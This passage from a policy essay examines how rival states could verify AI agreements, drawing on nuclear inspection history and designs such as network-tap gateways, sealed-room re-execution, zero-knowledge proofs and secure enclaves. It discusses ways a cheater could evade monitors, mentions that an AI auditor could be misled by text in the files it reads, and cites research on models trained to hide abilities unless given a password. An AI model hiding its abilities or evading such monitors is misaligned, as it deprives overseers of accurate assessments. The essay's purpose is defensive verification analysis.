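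This is the best example of a trial that became a working inspection system. The scientists had long mandates from governments, chose their own leaders and had most of the equipment running before diplomats finished the treaty in 1996. But even though most of the signals they exchanged came from earthquakes, which few governments have reason to hide, the Soviet Union did not propose exchanging full recordings until August 1986. AI logs would be more sensitive from the start. Daley, who wants joint trials for AI, notes that these trials could not take two decades.

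### Ten minutes beside a warhead

In 1989 the United States and the Soviet Union were arguing about nuclear cruise missiles on ships. The US government said nobody could verify a limit on them. According to Cochran, the physicist who led the American team, the Natural Resources Defense Council and the Soviet Academy of Sciences arranged a test of inspection methods without the US government, which opposed it.

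On 5 July the Soviet cruiser Slava was off Yalta with one nuclear-armed missile aboard. *The Black Sea Experiment* (Cochran, 2011) recounts that scientists tried seven kinds of detector. An American gamma-ray detector, about 70 centimetres from the warhead, identified uranium-235 and plutonium-239. Soviet helicopters carrying neutron detectors found the warhead from about 70 metres. Two of the Soviet systems missed it. All the scientists agreed that shielding could hide a warhead from such instruments.

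The Soviet side tried to limit leakage by allowing the Americans only ten minutes of measurement, and had an officer of the KGB, the Soviet security service, enforce the limit. The Americans collected data for about 24 minutes by adding "setup and calibration" periods. Cochran's team believed that a reading of less than an hour could not reveal the warhead's design. Russian weapons laboratories disagreed, with some justification. Scientists at Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, compared the published data with a library of American designs and worked out the general type of warhead. Cochran considers that harmless, but it supports Daley's warning about stored data, because limiting what the visitors could record did not stop experts elsewhere from combining the data with what they already knew.

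Information also leaked to the Soviet side. Cochran learned some months later that the Soviet Union had been using the helicopter system to count warheads on American ships.

The experiment did not produce a treaty. In December 1989 General Colin Powell, America's top military officer, still maintained that there was no effective way to verify such limits. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev each announced that they would remove short-range nuclear weapons from surface ships, and both countries did so without inspections.

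### Plutonium and the missing secrecy agreement

By 1994 Mikhailov was Russia's atomic energy minister. That March he and his American counterpart, Hazel O'Leary, agreed that each country would inspect plutonium from the other's dismantled warheads by the end of the year. *Progress Toward Mutual Reciprocal Inspections of Fissile Materials from Dismantled Nuclear Weapons* (Johnson and Gosnell, 1995) describes what followed.

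Russians visited Rocky Flats in Colorado in July, and Americans visited Seversk in Siberia in August. Each delegation walked through part of a plutonium store and then watched its hosts measure a few closed containers holding pits, the plutonium cores of warheads. The American instrument showed only whether the neutron count was above a level equivalent to about 100 grams of plutonium. The Russian instrument showed the actual count, which American rules would have kept secret for an American pit. An equal exchange therefore had to follow the stricter side's rules.

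Both delegations concluded that these readings could not distinguish a pit from any other lump of plutonium. This mattered because Russian reactors that supplied electricity were still producing new plutonium, so a full container was poor evidence of disarmament. The American side proposed measuring three properties: the mix of isotopes, the mass and the shape. In November the two teams tested this approach at Livermore on plutonium from outside the weapons stock. They measured the isotope ratio to within about 10% and the mass generally to within a factor of two, but could not agree on how to measure shape, or whether to measure it at all.

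Measuring real pits this way would have revealed secrets, so the governments first needed a legal agreement to protect the information they exchanged. In May 1995 Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin promised to conclude one "in the shortest possible time", according to the White House's *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1995). Their statement added that "no information will be exchanged until the respective arrangements enter into force". That October Russia broke off the talks without explanation. In *Progress in U.S./Russian Transparency and Fissile Material Disposition*, Cochran (1996) thinks hard-liners around Yeltsin were responsible.

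The presidents' condition prevented one-sided disclosure, but it also let either government stop every inspection by leaving one set of legal talks. The instruments were nearly ready by then. A and B would do better to settle the legal protection of secrets while their engineers are still at work, and to begin with measurements that do not need that protection.

### Devices that answer yes or no

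An information barrier measures something secret but shows only an agreed result, such as yes or no, so the secret itself need not be shared. The Trilateral Initiative, which Russia, the United States and the IAEA ran from 1996 to 2002, designed an inspection system around such devices. Shea's *The Trilateral Initiative* explains how an information barrier would be used to check a container of plutonium.

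1. Detectors record the gamma rays and neutrons coming from the closed container.
2. A computer behind the barrier works out the isotopes and the mass.
3. It checks whether there is at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240, as in both countries' weapons, and whether the mass exceeds an agreed minimum.
4. The inspectors see only "pass" or "fail".

The three parties considered confirming that each item was a warhead or a particular part of one, but decided that this would risk revealing too many secrets. Instead, the IAEA would have verified that each item contained weapons-grade plutonium, without establishing that the plutonium came from a weapon.

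They also needed to know how many containers to check. As a working rule, they assumed that a change in about 1% of the monitored stock could matter strategically. If a store held 1,000 containers and 10 were false, inspectors would have to measure about 260 randomly chosen containers to have a 95% chance of finding at least one false one.

By November 2001 the United States and Russia had almost agreed on a model contract with the IAEA, and the final report found no technical obstacle. But both countries had new presidents, and their governments decided, in Shea's words, to "call it a success, and walk away". Shea ran the IAEA's side of the project and had reason to think well of it, but engineers did demonstrate a prototype in 2009. Shea and Rockwood argue in *Nuclear Disarmament* that states could still use the model contract.

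### Building a box that both sides trust

The host fears that an information barrier could contain a hidden memory or transmitter that would carry its secrets away, while the inspector fears a hidden switch that would make the device show "pass" for anything. If either side builds the device alone, the other has good reason to refuse it.

Britain and Norway have worked on this problem since 2007. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) describes a battery-powered barrier that checks whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 is above a threshold. The two countries designed it together from standard commercial parts, which experts from both can examine. The engineers wrote its software twice, once in an ordinary programming language and once in low-level code closer to what the processor runs, to see which was easier to check for hidden instructions. In 2012 they tested the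 device on plutonium samples of hundreds of grams at Dounreay in Scotland. After improving the analysis, they tested the device again in 2014 on reference samples with known contents.

Once a device has measured a warhead, the host will not let it leave, in case it has stored data about the warhead. The inspectors must therefore examine the device before the measurement, and the host could tamper with it in between. One common proposal is to build several identical devices and let the inspectors choose at random which to take apart and which to use. If the host has rigged two out of ten, and the inspectors dismantle five and use one of the others, there is about a 9% chance that they will miss both rigged devices and then use one. Both sides still have to guard the chosen device with seals and cameras until the measurement is over.

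The two countries also practised inspections. In 2008 and 2009, Norway played a nuclear-armed host and Britain the inspector. They swapped roles in December 2010 at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, in an area that did not handle real dismantlement. The British hosts had orders to put security first and volunteer nothing. They withheld the building plans and would not describe how the warhead container was made. The Norwegians therefore could not judge whether their seals would hold, whether someone could fool the detector or whether material could leave by another route. Fire and explosives rules also cut their time, and the inspectors left unsure how the building fitted into the dismantlement process.

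This exercise is a useful warning for AI inspections. A device might correctly report that a group of chips had stayed under a limit, but A's inspectors would also need to know what else was in the building and how its parts were connected. Norway and the United Kingdom also leave other problems open, including how to interpret a "pass" from an unknown object outside a laboratory. At a workshop the two countries held in 2011, experts discussed how inspectors can know that an object entering the scheme is what the host says it is, which no barrier can establish by itself.

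### Comparing warheads without measuring them

In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (2012), Glaser, Barak and Goldston point out that checking a few properties can let false warheads through. They prefer to compare each item with a reference warhead, but an ordinary device would have to store the reference's secret measurements to do this. In a 2014 paper in *Nature*, the same three scientists proposed a comparison in which no instrument ever records those measurements.

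Their method uses bubble detectors, small containers of gel in which some of the neutrons passing through leave visible bubbles. The detectors have no electronics that could hide a switch or a memory. Suppose a beam of neutrons would add 1,800 bubbles to a detector at one position behind the reference warhead.

1. The host secretly puts 3,200 bubbles into that detector beforehand, so that the total will be 5,000. It does the same, with different numbers, at every other position.
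2. It prepares two such sets of detectors, one for the reference warhead and one for the item under test.
3. The inspector decides which set goes behind which object.
4. The host exposes both objects to the beam, and the inspector counts the bubbles.

If the objects are identical, every detector shows about 5,000, the same count an empty detector would show with nothing in front of the beam, so the inspector learns nothing about the warhead's design. The verifier in the map-colouring proof similarly never learns the colouring.

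If the test item is a fake that lets more neutrons through and adds 2,600 bubbles, the host could prepare one detector with 2,400 bubbles for the fake.

| Object | Detector prepared with 3,200 | Detector prepared with 2,400 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference warhead | 5,000 | 4,200 |
| Fake | 5,800 | 5,000 |

The host escapes detection only if the inspector happens to put each set behind the object it was prepared for, which has a 50% chance of happening. The chance of escaping five times in a row is 1 in 32, consistent with the 95% confidence that Glaser (2015) gives for five rounds.

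Random variation could still leak information. If the prepared number were always exactly 3,200, only the 1,800 new bubbles would vary between runs, by about 42 either way, and the inspector could infer the number of new bubbles from that spread. The host therefore varies the prepared number too, so that the total varies by about 71 whatever the warhead lets through. If the host makes an honest mistake in preparing a detector, it will leak some information, because the count will no longer be 5,000.

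The 2014 results came from computer simulations. In 2016 Sébastien Philippe, Goldston, Glaser and Francesco d'Errico reported a physical test with 14-million-electronvolt neutrons and bubble detectors. They used two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel instead of warheads, and could tell matching arrangements from different ones. In 2018 a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published another approach, in which they fired gamma rays at objects containing depleted uranium and looked for signals specific to particular isotopes. A foil disguised the readings, and the inspector did not know its composition. The method distinguished stand-ins for genuine warheads from hoaxes.

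None of these objects was a warhead. The comparison also shows only that two objects match, so if the reference were fake, every identical fake would pass. Inspectors could pick the reference at random from a deployed missile, as they picked missiles under New START, but both sides would then have to guard it between inspections. Most training runs are unique, so A and B would have no reference run to compare them with. They could more easily use comparison to check that chips or monitoring devices matched an approved model.

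### Trials without a cheat

Treaty records seldom show how often inspectors were fooled, because successful cheating stays secret. In a trial, someone can know the right answer in advance. The engineers who tested the British-Norwegian information barrier on reference samples, for example, could count its false passes and false failures, which nobody can do for inspections of a rival's arsenal.

But none of these trials tested a state that was trying hard to deceive. The Slava carried an unshielded warhead in an exposed launcher, and both explosions in 1988 took place at announced times and places. The British hosts in 2010 were secretive but were not trying to deceive Norway. Britain and the United States have also worked together on warhead inspections since 2000, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Joint U.S.-U.K. Report on Technical Cooperation for Arms Control* (2017). Close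 allies can find out whether a seal works or a procedure takes too long, but they learn much less about whether a rival would accept the equipment or find a way around it.

Small trials also give weak evidence about rare failures. If inspectors catch all 20 staged violations in a trial, their true miss rate for such violations could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. They would have to catch about 300 in a row to show that the rate was below 1%. Running that many tests would be cheap for software but expensive for visits to data centres.

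A and B could make a trial more realistic by each hiding a training run for the other to find. But a state that hid its run well would show its rival how it might cheat on a real agreement, so each would be tempted to withhold its best methods.

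## Prototypes and designs for checking training runs

If A and B each hid a training run for the other to find, their inspectors would need a way to tell what a hall of chips had computed. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) measured A100s, an older Nvidia AI chip, and found that power readings alone put only a weak limit on hidden work. The limit tightens if the verifier can rule out some kinds of work. When the hidden work had to be a realistic AI calculation, it used 2.53 picojoules per operation instead of 0.51, so the same unexplained electricity could power only a fifth as many operations.

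To learn more, A needs evidence from inside the computation, where B keeps its code, data and weights.

### Re-running part of the work

The most direct check is to repeat the computation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how this works for training. The developer regularly saves a snapshot of the weights and records which data it used between snapshots. A verifier can load one snapshot, repeat the training steps up to the next, and compare the result with the snapshot the developer saved.

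Suppose B trains a model in 100,000 steps and saves a snapshot every 100, which gives 1,000 segments. If B faked 10% of the segments, re-running 30 random ones would have a 96% chance of exposing at least one fake, using 3% of the original computation. But the verifier needs the weights, the data and the training program for every segment it repeats.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) presents AFTUNE, a working system that keeps the weights secret. It is meant for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a model (train it further on new data). The system cuts the work into blocks and hashes the data passing between them. The customer then picks blocks at random, and a secure processor re-runs them without showing the customer the model. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that such hash commitments made training 11% to 36% slower. For a model with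 14 billion weights, the system stored 179 to 304 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples. At that rate, a million examples would need roughly 90 to 150 terabytes.

This is the closest thing to a working check on training, but the customer has to trust the company that made the secure processor, which would be much harder for rival states.

### Network taps and a sealed room

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes a system for states that do not trust any of each other's electronics. Cankaya designed it first for inference, which means running a finished model to answer users. If A were checking a data centre in B, the system would work as follows.

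1. Devices called network taps copy everything that passes between a group of B's AI servers and the outside world, and hash it in small slices.
2. Only the hashes go to A. A glass splitter gives B the same signal, and B recalculates the hashes to make sure that the taps are sending nothing else.
3. B keeps the traffic itself and lists what each stretch of it was, such as an answer to a user or a file transfer.
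4. A picks hashes at random and sends its choices in through a one-way link.
5. B puts the matching records into a sealed room in its own data centre, along with the weights and settings needed to repeat the work.
6. In the room, separate computers trusted by A, B and a third party check the records against the hashes, re-run the computation and test the result against the agreed rules.
7. If the computers agree, a short agreed message leaves the room. By default it contains only the hashes that A challenged.

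The hashes commit B to its records, and A can recheck old records with better software, so to cheat, B would have to guess what future checks might find.

Each state has to trust only its own computer in the room. The parts that both must inspect are simple optical ones, such as fibre splitters, which have no circuits that could hide anything. This avoids the problem faced by designers of information barriers for warheads, who needed one electronic device that both sides would accept. If A's trusted computer is too slow to re-run a large model, it can pass the inputs to a fast chip that A does not trust. The computer withholds B's claimed result from the chip so that the chip cannot fake a match.

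B fails outright if it cannot produce a record that matches a challenged hash. If the re-run gives a different result, or the computers disagree, the two sides have to investigate, but Cankaya does not specify how. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that could settle some disagreements. When two computers report different results and at least one is honest, a referee can identify the honest one in a number of steps that grows only with the logarithm of the model's size. Such methods generally work by repeatedly halving the disputed part of the calculation until the referee has only one small operation to check.

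Nobody has built the whole system. Cankaya wants it to use existing parts, cost less than 10% (preferably less than 1%) as much as the hardware it monitors, and take weeks or months to install. He has shown that software can exactly reproduce the output of Qwen3 4B, a small Chinese model. The outputs could otherwise differ because AI chips round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits.

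Training is harder to re-run than inference because each training step depends on all the steps before it and may involve every chip in the data centre, whereas an answer to a user is a small, separate piece of work. *If you can't trust then verify* warns that an audit could require the whole data centre to repeat its work from the last snapshot. The essay also speculates that newer training methods could help, because they divide the chips into islands that exchange results only occasionally, and a verifier could re-run one island's work.

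A reader of Cankaya's draft objected that exact repeatability would require every program in a data centre to behave identically each time, and that the cost would drive work onto unmonitored chips. Cankaya replied that most inference software is already repeatable under fixed conditions. The reader accepted this for inference but not for training, and Cankaya suggests starting with inference and relying on tests of finished models until training checks are ready. At first, the system could therefore help A establish that chips B had declared for inference were not secretly being used to train a model, but it could not yet confirm the declared size of a training run.

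### Fingerprinting a cluster's traffic

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed design for the taps. A gateway sits between a data centre's network and the outside world and hashes the contents of everything that crosses. B could hide a message in the freely chosen numbers in each data packet's header, so the gateway overwrites these with random ones. It then releases the packets on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries little information.

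To generate the random numbers, each state commits to a number, both reveal their numbers, and the gateway combines the two. This is done so that neither state can choose the random numbers itself and use them to send messages.

The largest remaining gap is in the answers that B's models give. If a re-run does not match exactly, A has to tolerate small differences, which B could use to hide data. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that B could hide about 0.1 bits per token (a word or part of a word). With 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second, that comes to 40 megabits a second, enough to move a one-terabyte model out of the building in under three days. This worst case assumes that B controls every answer and runs all its chips at full capacity. Exactly repeatable inference would close most of the gap, and Cankaya and colleagues cite software published by DeepSeek as evidence that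 this is practical at scale.

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a similar system that commits to encrypted traffic and challenges random outputs. It measures compliance by how well a permitted computation predicts each token, because better predictions leave less room for hidden data.

So far the gateway exists only as a design and a software simulation. The simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, some 2,500 times as much. Other engineers have built equipment that performs some of the gateway's functions at or near the speed of such a link. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months.

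Even a perfect gateway would show only what entered and left. A secretly trained model is large, so B would have trouble getting it out unnoticed, but B could slip out the result of a hidden computation if it fit into a few bits. The design also assumes that guards and sensors stop B from bypassing the gateway.

### What 3,000 samples can show

Suppose 0.1% of B's records show a violation. If A checks 3,000 records at random, the chance of missing every violation is 0.999^3000, or about 5%, so A has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. With 300 records, the chance of finding one is only 26%. As a rule of thumb, if n random samples are all clean, A can be 95% sure that violations make up less than 3/n of the records.

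The total number of records does not matter, so A could check a huge data centre as easily as a small one. Suppose B has 200,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second. Together the chips perform 2.5 × 10^27 operations a year. A secret run of 10^25 FLOP, spread evenly over the year to make it less conspicuous, would use 0.4% of that. If each record covers the same amount of computation, the run would also account for 0.4% of the records. At 3,000 samples a day, A would almost certainly pick one of the run's records on the first day.

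This assumes that the secret run leaves some record that fails inspection, and that the inspection detects every violation in the records sampled. If it misses half of the violations, A needs about 6,000 samples instead of 3,000.

Honest errors cause more trouble. If one honest record in 10,000 fails to reproduce because of a fault, 3,000 samples a day will produce about 110 false alarms a year. A might forgive one unexplained failure in each batch of 3,000, but then a cheat with violations in 0.1% of its records would escape 20% of the time instead of 5%. A would need batches of about 4,700 to restore the 5% rate. Readers of Cankaya's draft made a similar point about rules that require judgement, such as a ban on using AI for certain purposes. An AI inspector would raise many false alarms, and a cheat could hope that A learned to ignore them.

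### Equal challenges, answered in turn

Cankaya's system checks one state at a time. To make it reciprocal, states A and B could publish their hashes at the same moment each day and then take turns answering an equal number of challenges. Exchanging the hashes carries almost no risk because they reveal practically nothing.

Suppose states A and B each answer 3,000 challenges in ten rounds of 300, and A answers first in every round. B can stop after receiving A's answers and before giving its own. The table shows what each state would know at that point if every answer so far had been clean.

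| B stops in round | Answers B has | B can rule out violations above | Answers A has | A can rule out violations above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 1% | 0 | no limit |
| 2 | 600 | 0.5% | 300 | 1% |
| 5 | 1,500 | 0.2% | 1,200 | 0.25% |
| 10 | 3,000 | 0.1% | 2,700 | 0.11% |

B is never more than 300 answers ahead, and its advantage shrinks with each round. The states could make the first round smaller or take turns going first. More importantly, if B defaults, it gains only extra confidence that A is complying, plus anything that leaked from the sealed room. This is much less valuable than the training method or set of weights it could gain by defaulting in an exchange of secrets.

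B has another reason to stop, because it sees A's choice of records before answering. If violations make up 0.1% of B's records, each batch of 300 has a 26% chance of containing at least one. When a batch does, B could claim a technical fault and withdraw. The agreement would therefore have to treat an unanswered challenge as a failed one.

Equal numbers of challenges are fair only if the two states have similar amounts of computing power. If A has 2 million chips and B has 200,000, then 0.1% of A's work is ten times as much computation as 0.1% of B's. To rule out a secret run of the same size in both countries, B would have to check 30,000 of A's records for every 3,000 of B's records that A checked. A might object to answering ten times as many challenges, although each of its answers would reveal no more than each of B's.

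### Proofs that need no sealed room

With a zero-knowledge proof, B could show that a committed model had produced a particular answer without giving the model to any device that A controls. Xia and colleagues compare recent systems, including zkLLM for inference and VeriLoRA for a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute by changing only a small addition to the model. Two other projects concern training. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proves individual fine-tuning steps and combines the proofs. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves how well a finished model performs on a test.

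| System | What it proves | Parameters | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | One pass over 2,048 tokens | 13 billion | 803 seconds on one A100 |
| Attestable | Text generated by Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 1 second for 53 tokens on one H100 |
| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step | 3 to 13 billion | 122 to 249 seconds on one A100 |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | One fine-tuning step | not stated | 17 to 31 seconds on two to four graphics chips |
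| Liang and colleagues | A test score on 512 tokens | 13 billion | 131 seconds on one A100, for the main operations |

These times come from different hardware and settings, so they show what is possible but can't be used to rank the systems. The company Attestable reported its figure on its own blog. Checking a proof is much faster than producing it. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, a laptop checked the final 4.1-megabyte proof for a whole training job in under a fifth of a second.

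Proofs take so long to produce partly because they use exact arithmetic, often on 256-bit numbers, while AI chips are fastest with 8- or 16-bit numbers. The prover must also account for every intermediate value. One fine-tuning step for a model with 7 billion parameters uses about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, and it fits on one chip only because the program processes the model one layer at a time.

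When Xia and colleagues ran VeriLoRA on a model of that size with 2,048 tokens, the proof took 253 seconds, about 11,100 times as long as the fine-tuning step itself. If the same ratio held for a month-long training run on 10,000 chips, proving every step would occupy all of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips for about five and a half months. Full training would probably take more computation to prove than this kind of fine-tuning.

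Random sampling greatly reduces the computation needed for proofs of inference. At zkLLM's speed, one chip can produce about 108 proofs a day, so B could answer 3,000 challenges a day with 28 chips. Cankaya calculates that a model 100 times larger would need ten times as many chips for the same number of proofs. This estimate is extrapolated from a trend in much smaller models, but even 280 chips would be only 0.14% of a fleet of 200,000.

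In Liang and colleagues' method, the developer proves the finished model's score on a test instead of proving the training steps. The developer commits to the model before the auditor chooses the test texts, so it cannot adjust the model to suit them. The proof takes the same time however long the training lasted, but it does not show how much computation the training used, so it could not be used to enforce a compute threshold.

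*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) describes a design that would cover full training. The developer commits to a training plan before the run starts, the chips commit to their intermediate results as they work, and monitors record the traffic between them. Proofs that use the same rounded arithmetic as the chips then show that the results follow from the plan. Peigné and colleagues estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months and add less than 10% to the cost of training. They also list 13 unsolved research and engineering problems, so the estimate is best read as a research target.

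That design keeps the plan private, which most proofs of training do not. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that these proofs hide the data and the model but usually reveal the training procedure, because the verifier needs it to check the proof. A and B would probably guard their procedures more closely than almost anything else.

A valid proof can also establish less than it appears to. Xia and colleagues describe models that have the declared number of parameters but whose weights make them behave like much smaller ones. A proof of correct inference would still pass for these models. A proof about one training run also cannot show that B carried out no others.

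### Secure enclaves and chips that report

A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor that hides its data from the machine's operator. It can also issue an attestation, a statement identifying the program it is running, signed with a key traceable to the chip's manufacturer. If B trained a model inside enclaves, an approved program could count the operations, and the chips could sign the total without revealing the weights.

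Cloud companies already sell access to enclaves, which are much faster than zero-knowledge proofs. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) ran Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, in Microsoft's cloud on an Nvidia H100 in secure mode.

Using enclaves would require both states to trust the manufacturer. American companies design the leading enclaves, so China would have to believe that the US government could not obtain the signing keys or a backdoor. The United States would also need confidence that a Chinese operator who owned the chips for years could not extract a key. Anyone with a genuine key could sign a false statement that a program had run. Cankaya doubts that rival governments would accept these risks, and would use enclaves at most as one safeguard among several. According to Peigné and colleagues, designing new chips that both sides could trust would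 take six to ten years.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal by the researcher Yonadav Shavit in which software built into each chip would regularly save and hash snapshots of the weights during training. Inspectors would later examine the logs of a random sample of chips. This would link each snapshot to a particular chip, which ordinary training records cannot do. However, both states would again have to trust the chips.

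Other proposals in the same paper would require every party to sign a large training run cryptographically before it could start. A and B could then each refuse to sign the other's next run until both had delivered their declarations. This would also give each state a veto over the other's AI industry, and neither is likely to accept that for its most important runs.

### How much a yes or no can give away

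Both the sealed room and the enclave are meant to release very short answers, but many short answers can together reveal much more. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes an AI auditor that works inside an enclave, reads the inspected party's private files, and answers questions about them with true, false, unsure or error. A limit on the number of questions keeps the total leakage to about 80 bits a session. That is about 40 answers, since an answer with four possible values carries at most two bits.

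Eighty bits, or ten characters of ordinary text, are far too few to hold a model's weights, but they could reveal how many layers a model has, roughly how much data it was trained on and whether B uses a technique that A has been considering. The number of bits does not measure their value. A verifier with daily sessions would also obtain another 80 bits each day.

The content of the questions therefore matters as much as their number. Cankaya would have both sides sign the inspection program before the sealed room's computers run it, so that neither could add its own questions. He would also limit the number of faults, because each deliberate fault can leak one bit of information. He wants tighter protection around the sealed room than around B's ordinary servers, because a small hidden channel out of the servers is too slow to help a cheat much, but even a few bits leaked from a room containing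 B's weights could matter.

An AI auditor could also make mistakes or be misled by text in the files it reads. A more capable auditor would help, and one version of the auditor in *Agentic Witnessing* sends harder questions to outside models such as GPT or Gemini. Rival states could not use that version, because sensitive material would leave the enclave.

### What inspectors could do without the technology

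Three large reports published in 2025 differ in emphasis on how much of this technology states would need. Harack and colleagues make pessimistic technical and political assumptions, yet conclude that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features in the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through protected channels for whistleblowers. They warn that many of the devices do not exist yet or have not faced serious attempts to defeat them.

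The third report is *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It gives separate time estimates for many of its mechanisms. Scher and Thiergart estimate one to five years for a mechanism that would cover inference, because a minimal version could come quickly but a robust one might need new hardware. They estimate one to four years for AI systems that could work on secret data and release only a harmless result.

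Cankaya and colleagues point out that all three reports include methods that work outside the chips. Baker and colleagues include a layer of network taps, and Harack and colleagues propose a "digital perimeter" that commits to a cluster's traffic. Scher and Thiergart consider limiting the speed of the connections between groups of chips. Chips need to exchange much more data during large training runs than when answering users, so slow connections would leave a data centre useful for inference but poor at training.

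This last method suits human inspectors, who can trace cables and check that nobody has replaced the slow equipment. A summary of the MIRI report describes a low-technology way to track chips, in which international inspectors visit data centres, count the chips, look for tampering and install cameras. The alternative is to build chips that report their own location, but that would not help with the millions already in use.

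Inspectors can also confirm that a hall of chips is switched off, but they cannot tell by looking what a working chip is computing. A rule that allows some training runs and forbids others therefore still needs records, re-execution or proofs. States that wanted an agreement soon could choose cruder rules that inspectors can check, such as a limit on the number of chips or on how they are connected, though these would also restrict much harmless work.

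None of the technical systems can find an undeclared data centre. Cankaya and colleagues leave the problem out of their design, and Cankaya told a reader who pressed him on it that the solutions were more political than technical. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would move nearly all AI chips into monitored facilities. They expect this to be straightforward to verify for the largest sites, because intelligence agencies probably already know where those are. Smaller sites would still be hard to find, and a taps-and-hashes system in every declared building would make an undeclared one more valuable to anyone who wanted to cheat.

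## Tests of AI capabilities under mutual secrecy

A could learn from a complete record of B's training runs how much computation B had used, but not what the finished models could do. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have done more than extra computation to improve AI models in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations each.

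### What is left of a compute threshold

California and New York use 10^26 operations as the threshold for their main AI safety laws, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), so a test based on computation alone would exclude most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models. Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10^25. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most competitors because he thinks it trains models more efficiently. If he is right, models trained with the same amount of computation can differ considerably in capability, and one party could misjudge the other's models even from an accurate declaration of computation.

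The largest models may still be above the old threshold. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out that "most" does not rule out Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models having used more.

A and B set their threshold at 10^25 operations, which would probably still cover many leading models, but not for long. If the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in a little over two years. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s could then train it in about ten months instead of almost eight years. The states could keep lowering the threshold, but each cut would cover more harmless runs. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) warned that better algorithms would gradually weaken the link between a fixed threshold and risk.

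机器之心 reports that Kaplan expects a developer could stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26 operations. He still calls computation perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and later stages of training all use it. A state's total computing power may therefore be a better indicator of its AI capabilities than the size of its largest run. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies disclose how they divide all their computing power and that an independent auditor check the figures. In its example, a company uses 64% to make its models more capable and 19% to serve customers. A and B could exchange such percentages, though each would learn what share the other devotes to making its models more capable.

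Inspectors can still use a compute threshold to decide which models to test first. To know what those models can do, A and B would have to exchange test results. They might need the results to enforce a rule about capabilities, such as a ban on releasing models that can help build biological weapons, or to find out whether either side was close to a decisive lead.

### What a score depends on

The usefulness of a score depends first on the test. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) describes how models have come close to full marks on many tests that once showed their limits. If A's and B's models both score 98%, the states learn very little about which is ahead. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the evaluation group METR has the same trouble with tests of AI research skills.

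A model's test score also depends on how hard the tester tries. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem, one attempt will usually fail, but 50 independent attempts have a 92% chance of producing at least one solution. Better instructions, extra tools and more time to reason also raise scores. Anthropic's chart compares Claude at its best internal settings with OpenAI's models at their public settings, so it partly reflects a difference in testing effort.

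A developer can also make a model look weak on purpose. In 2024 researchers trained language models to hide certain abilities unless the user supplied a password. Other researchers found that a little more training on good examples usually brought such abilities back. A serious test of B's model would therefore include some training as well as questions, and A can train the model only with some form of access to its weights.

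Finally, the owner of the tested model may have a better one. Anthropic's capability index combines many tests into one number. 机器之心 gives 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model, and 186.3 for an unreleased model from November. This 6.9-point gap is larger than the 4.7-point gap between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Someone who tested every Claude model on sale in early December would have underestimated the capabilities of Anthropic's best model.

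### Two rivals publish their curves

Those figures are public because of a small reciprocal disclosure. On 22 November 2026, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's pretraining losses since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining loss measures how badly a language model predicts text, which it learns to do in the first stage of training. Pachocki wanted developers to agree on limits based partly on this measure, and he accepted that competitors would get a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood. Twelve days later Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve, "responding in kind".

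Pachocki moved first without setting conditions, much as Osgood recommended, and his rival matched him. But both companies are American and want common standards. Each chose what to show, and neither revealed how it had achieved its results.

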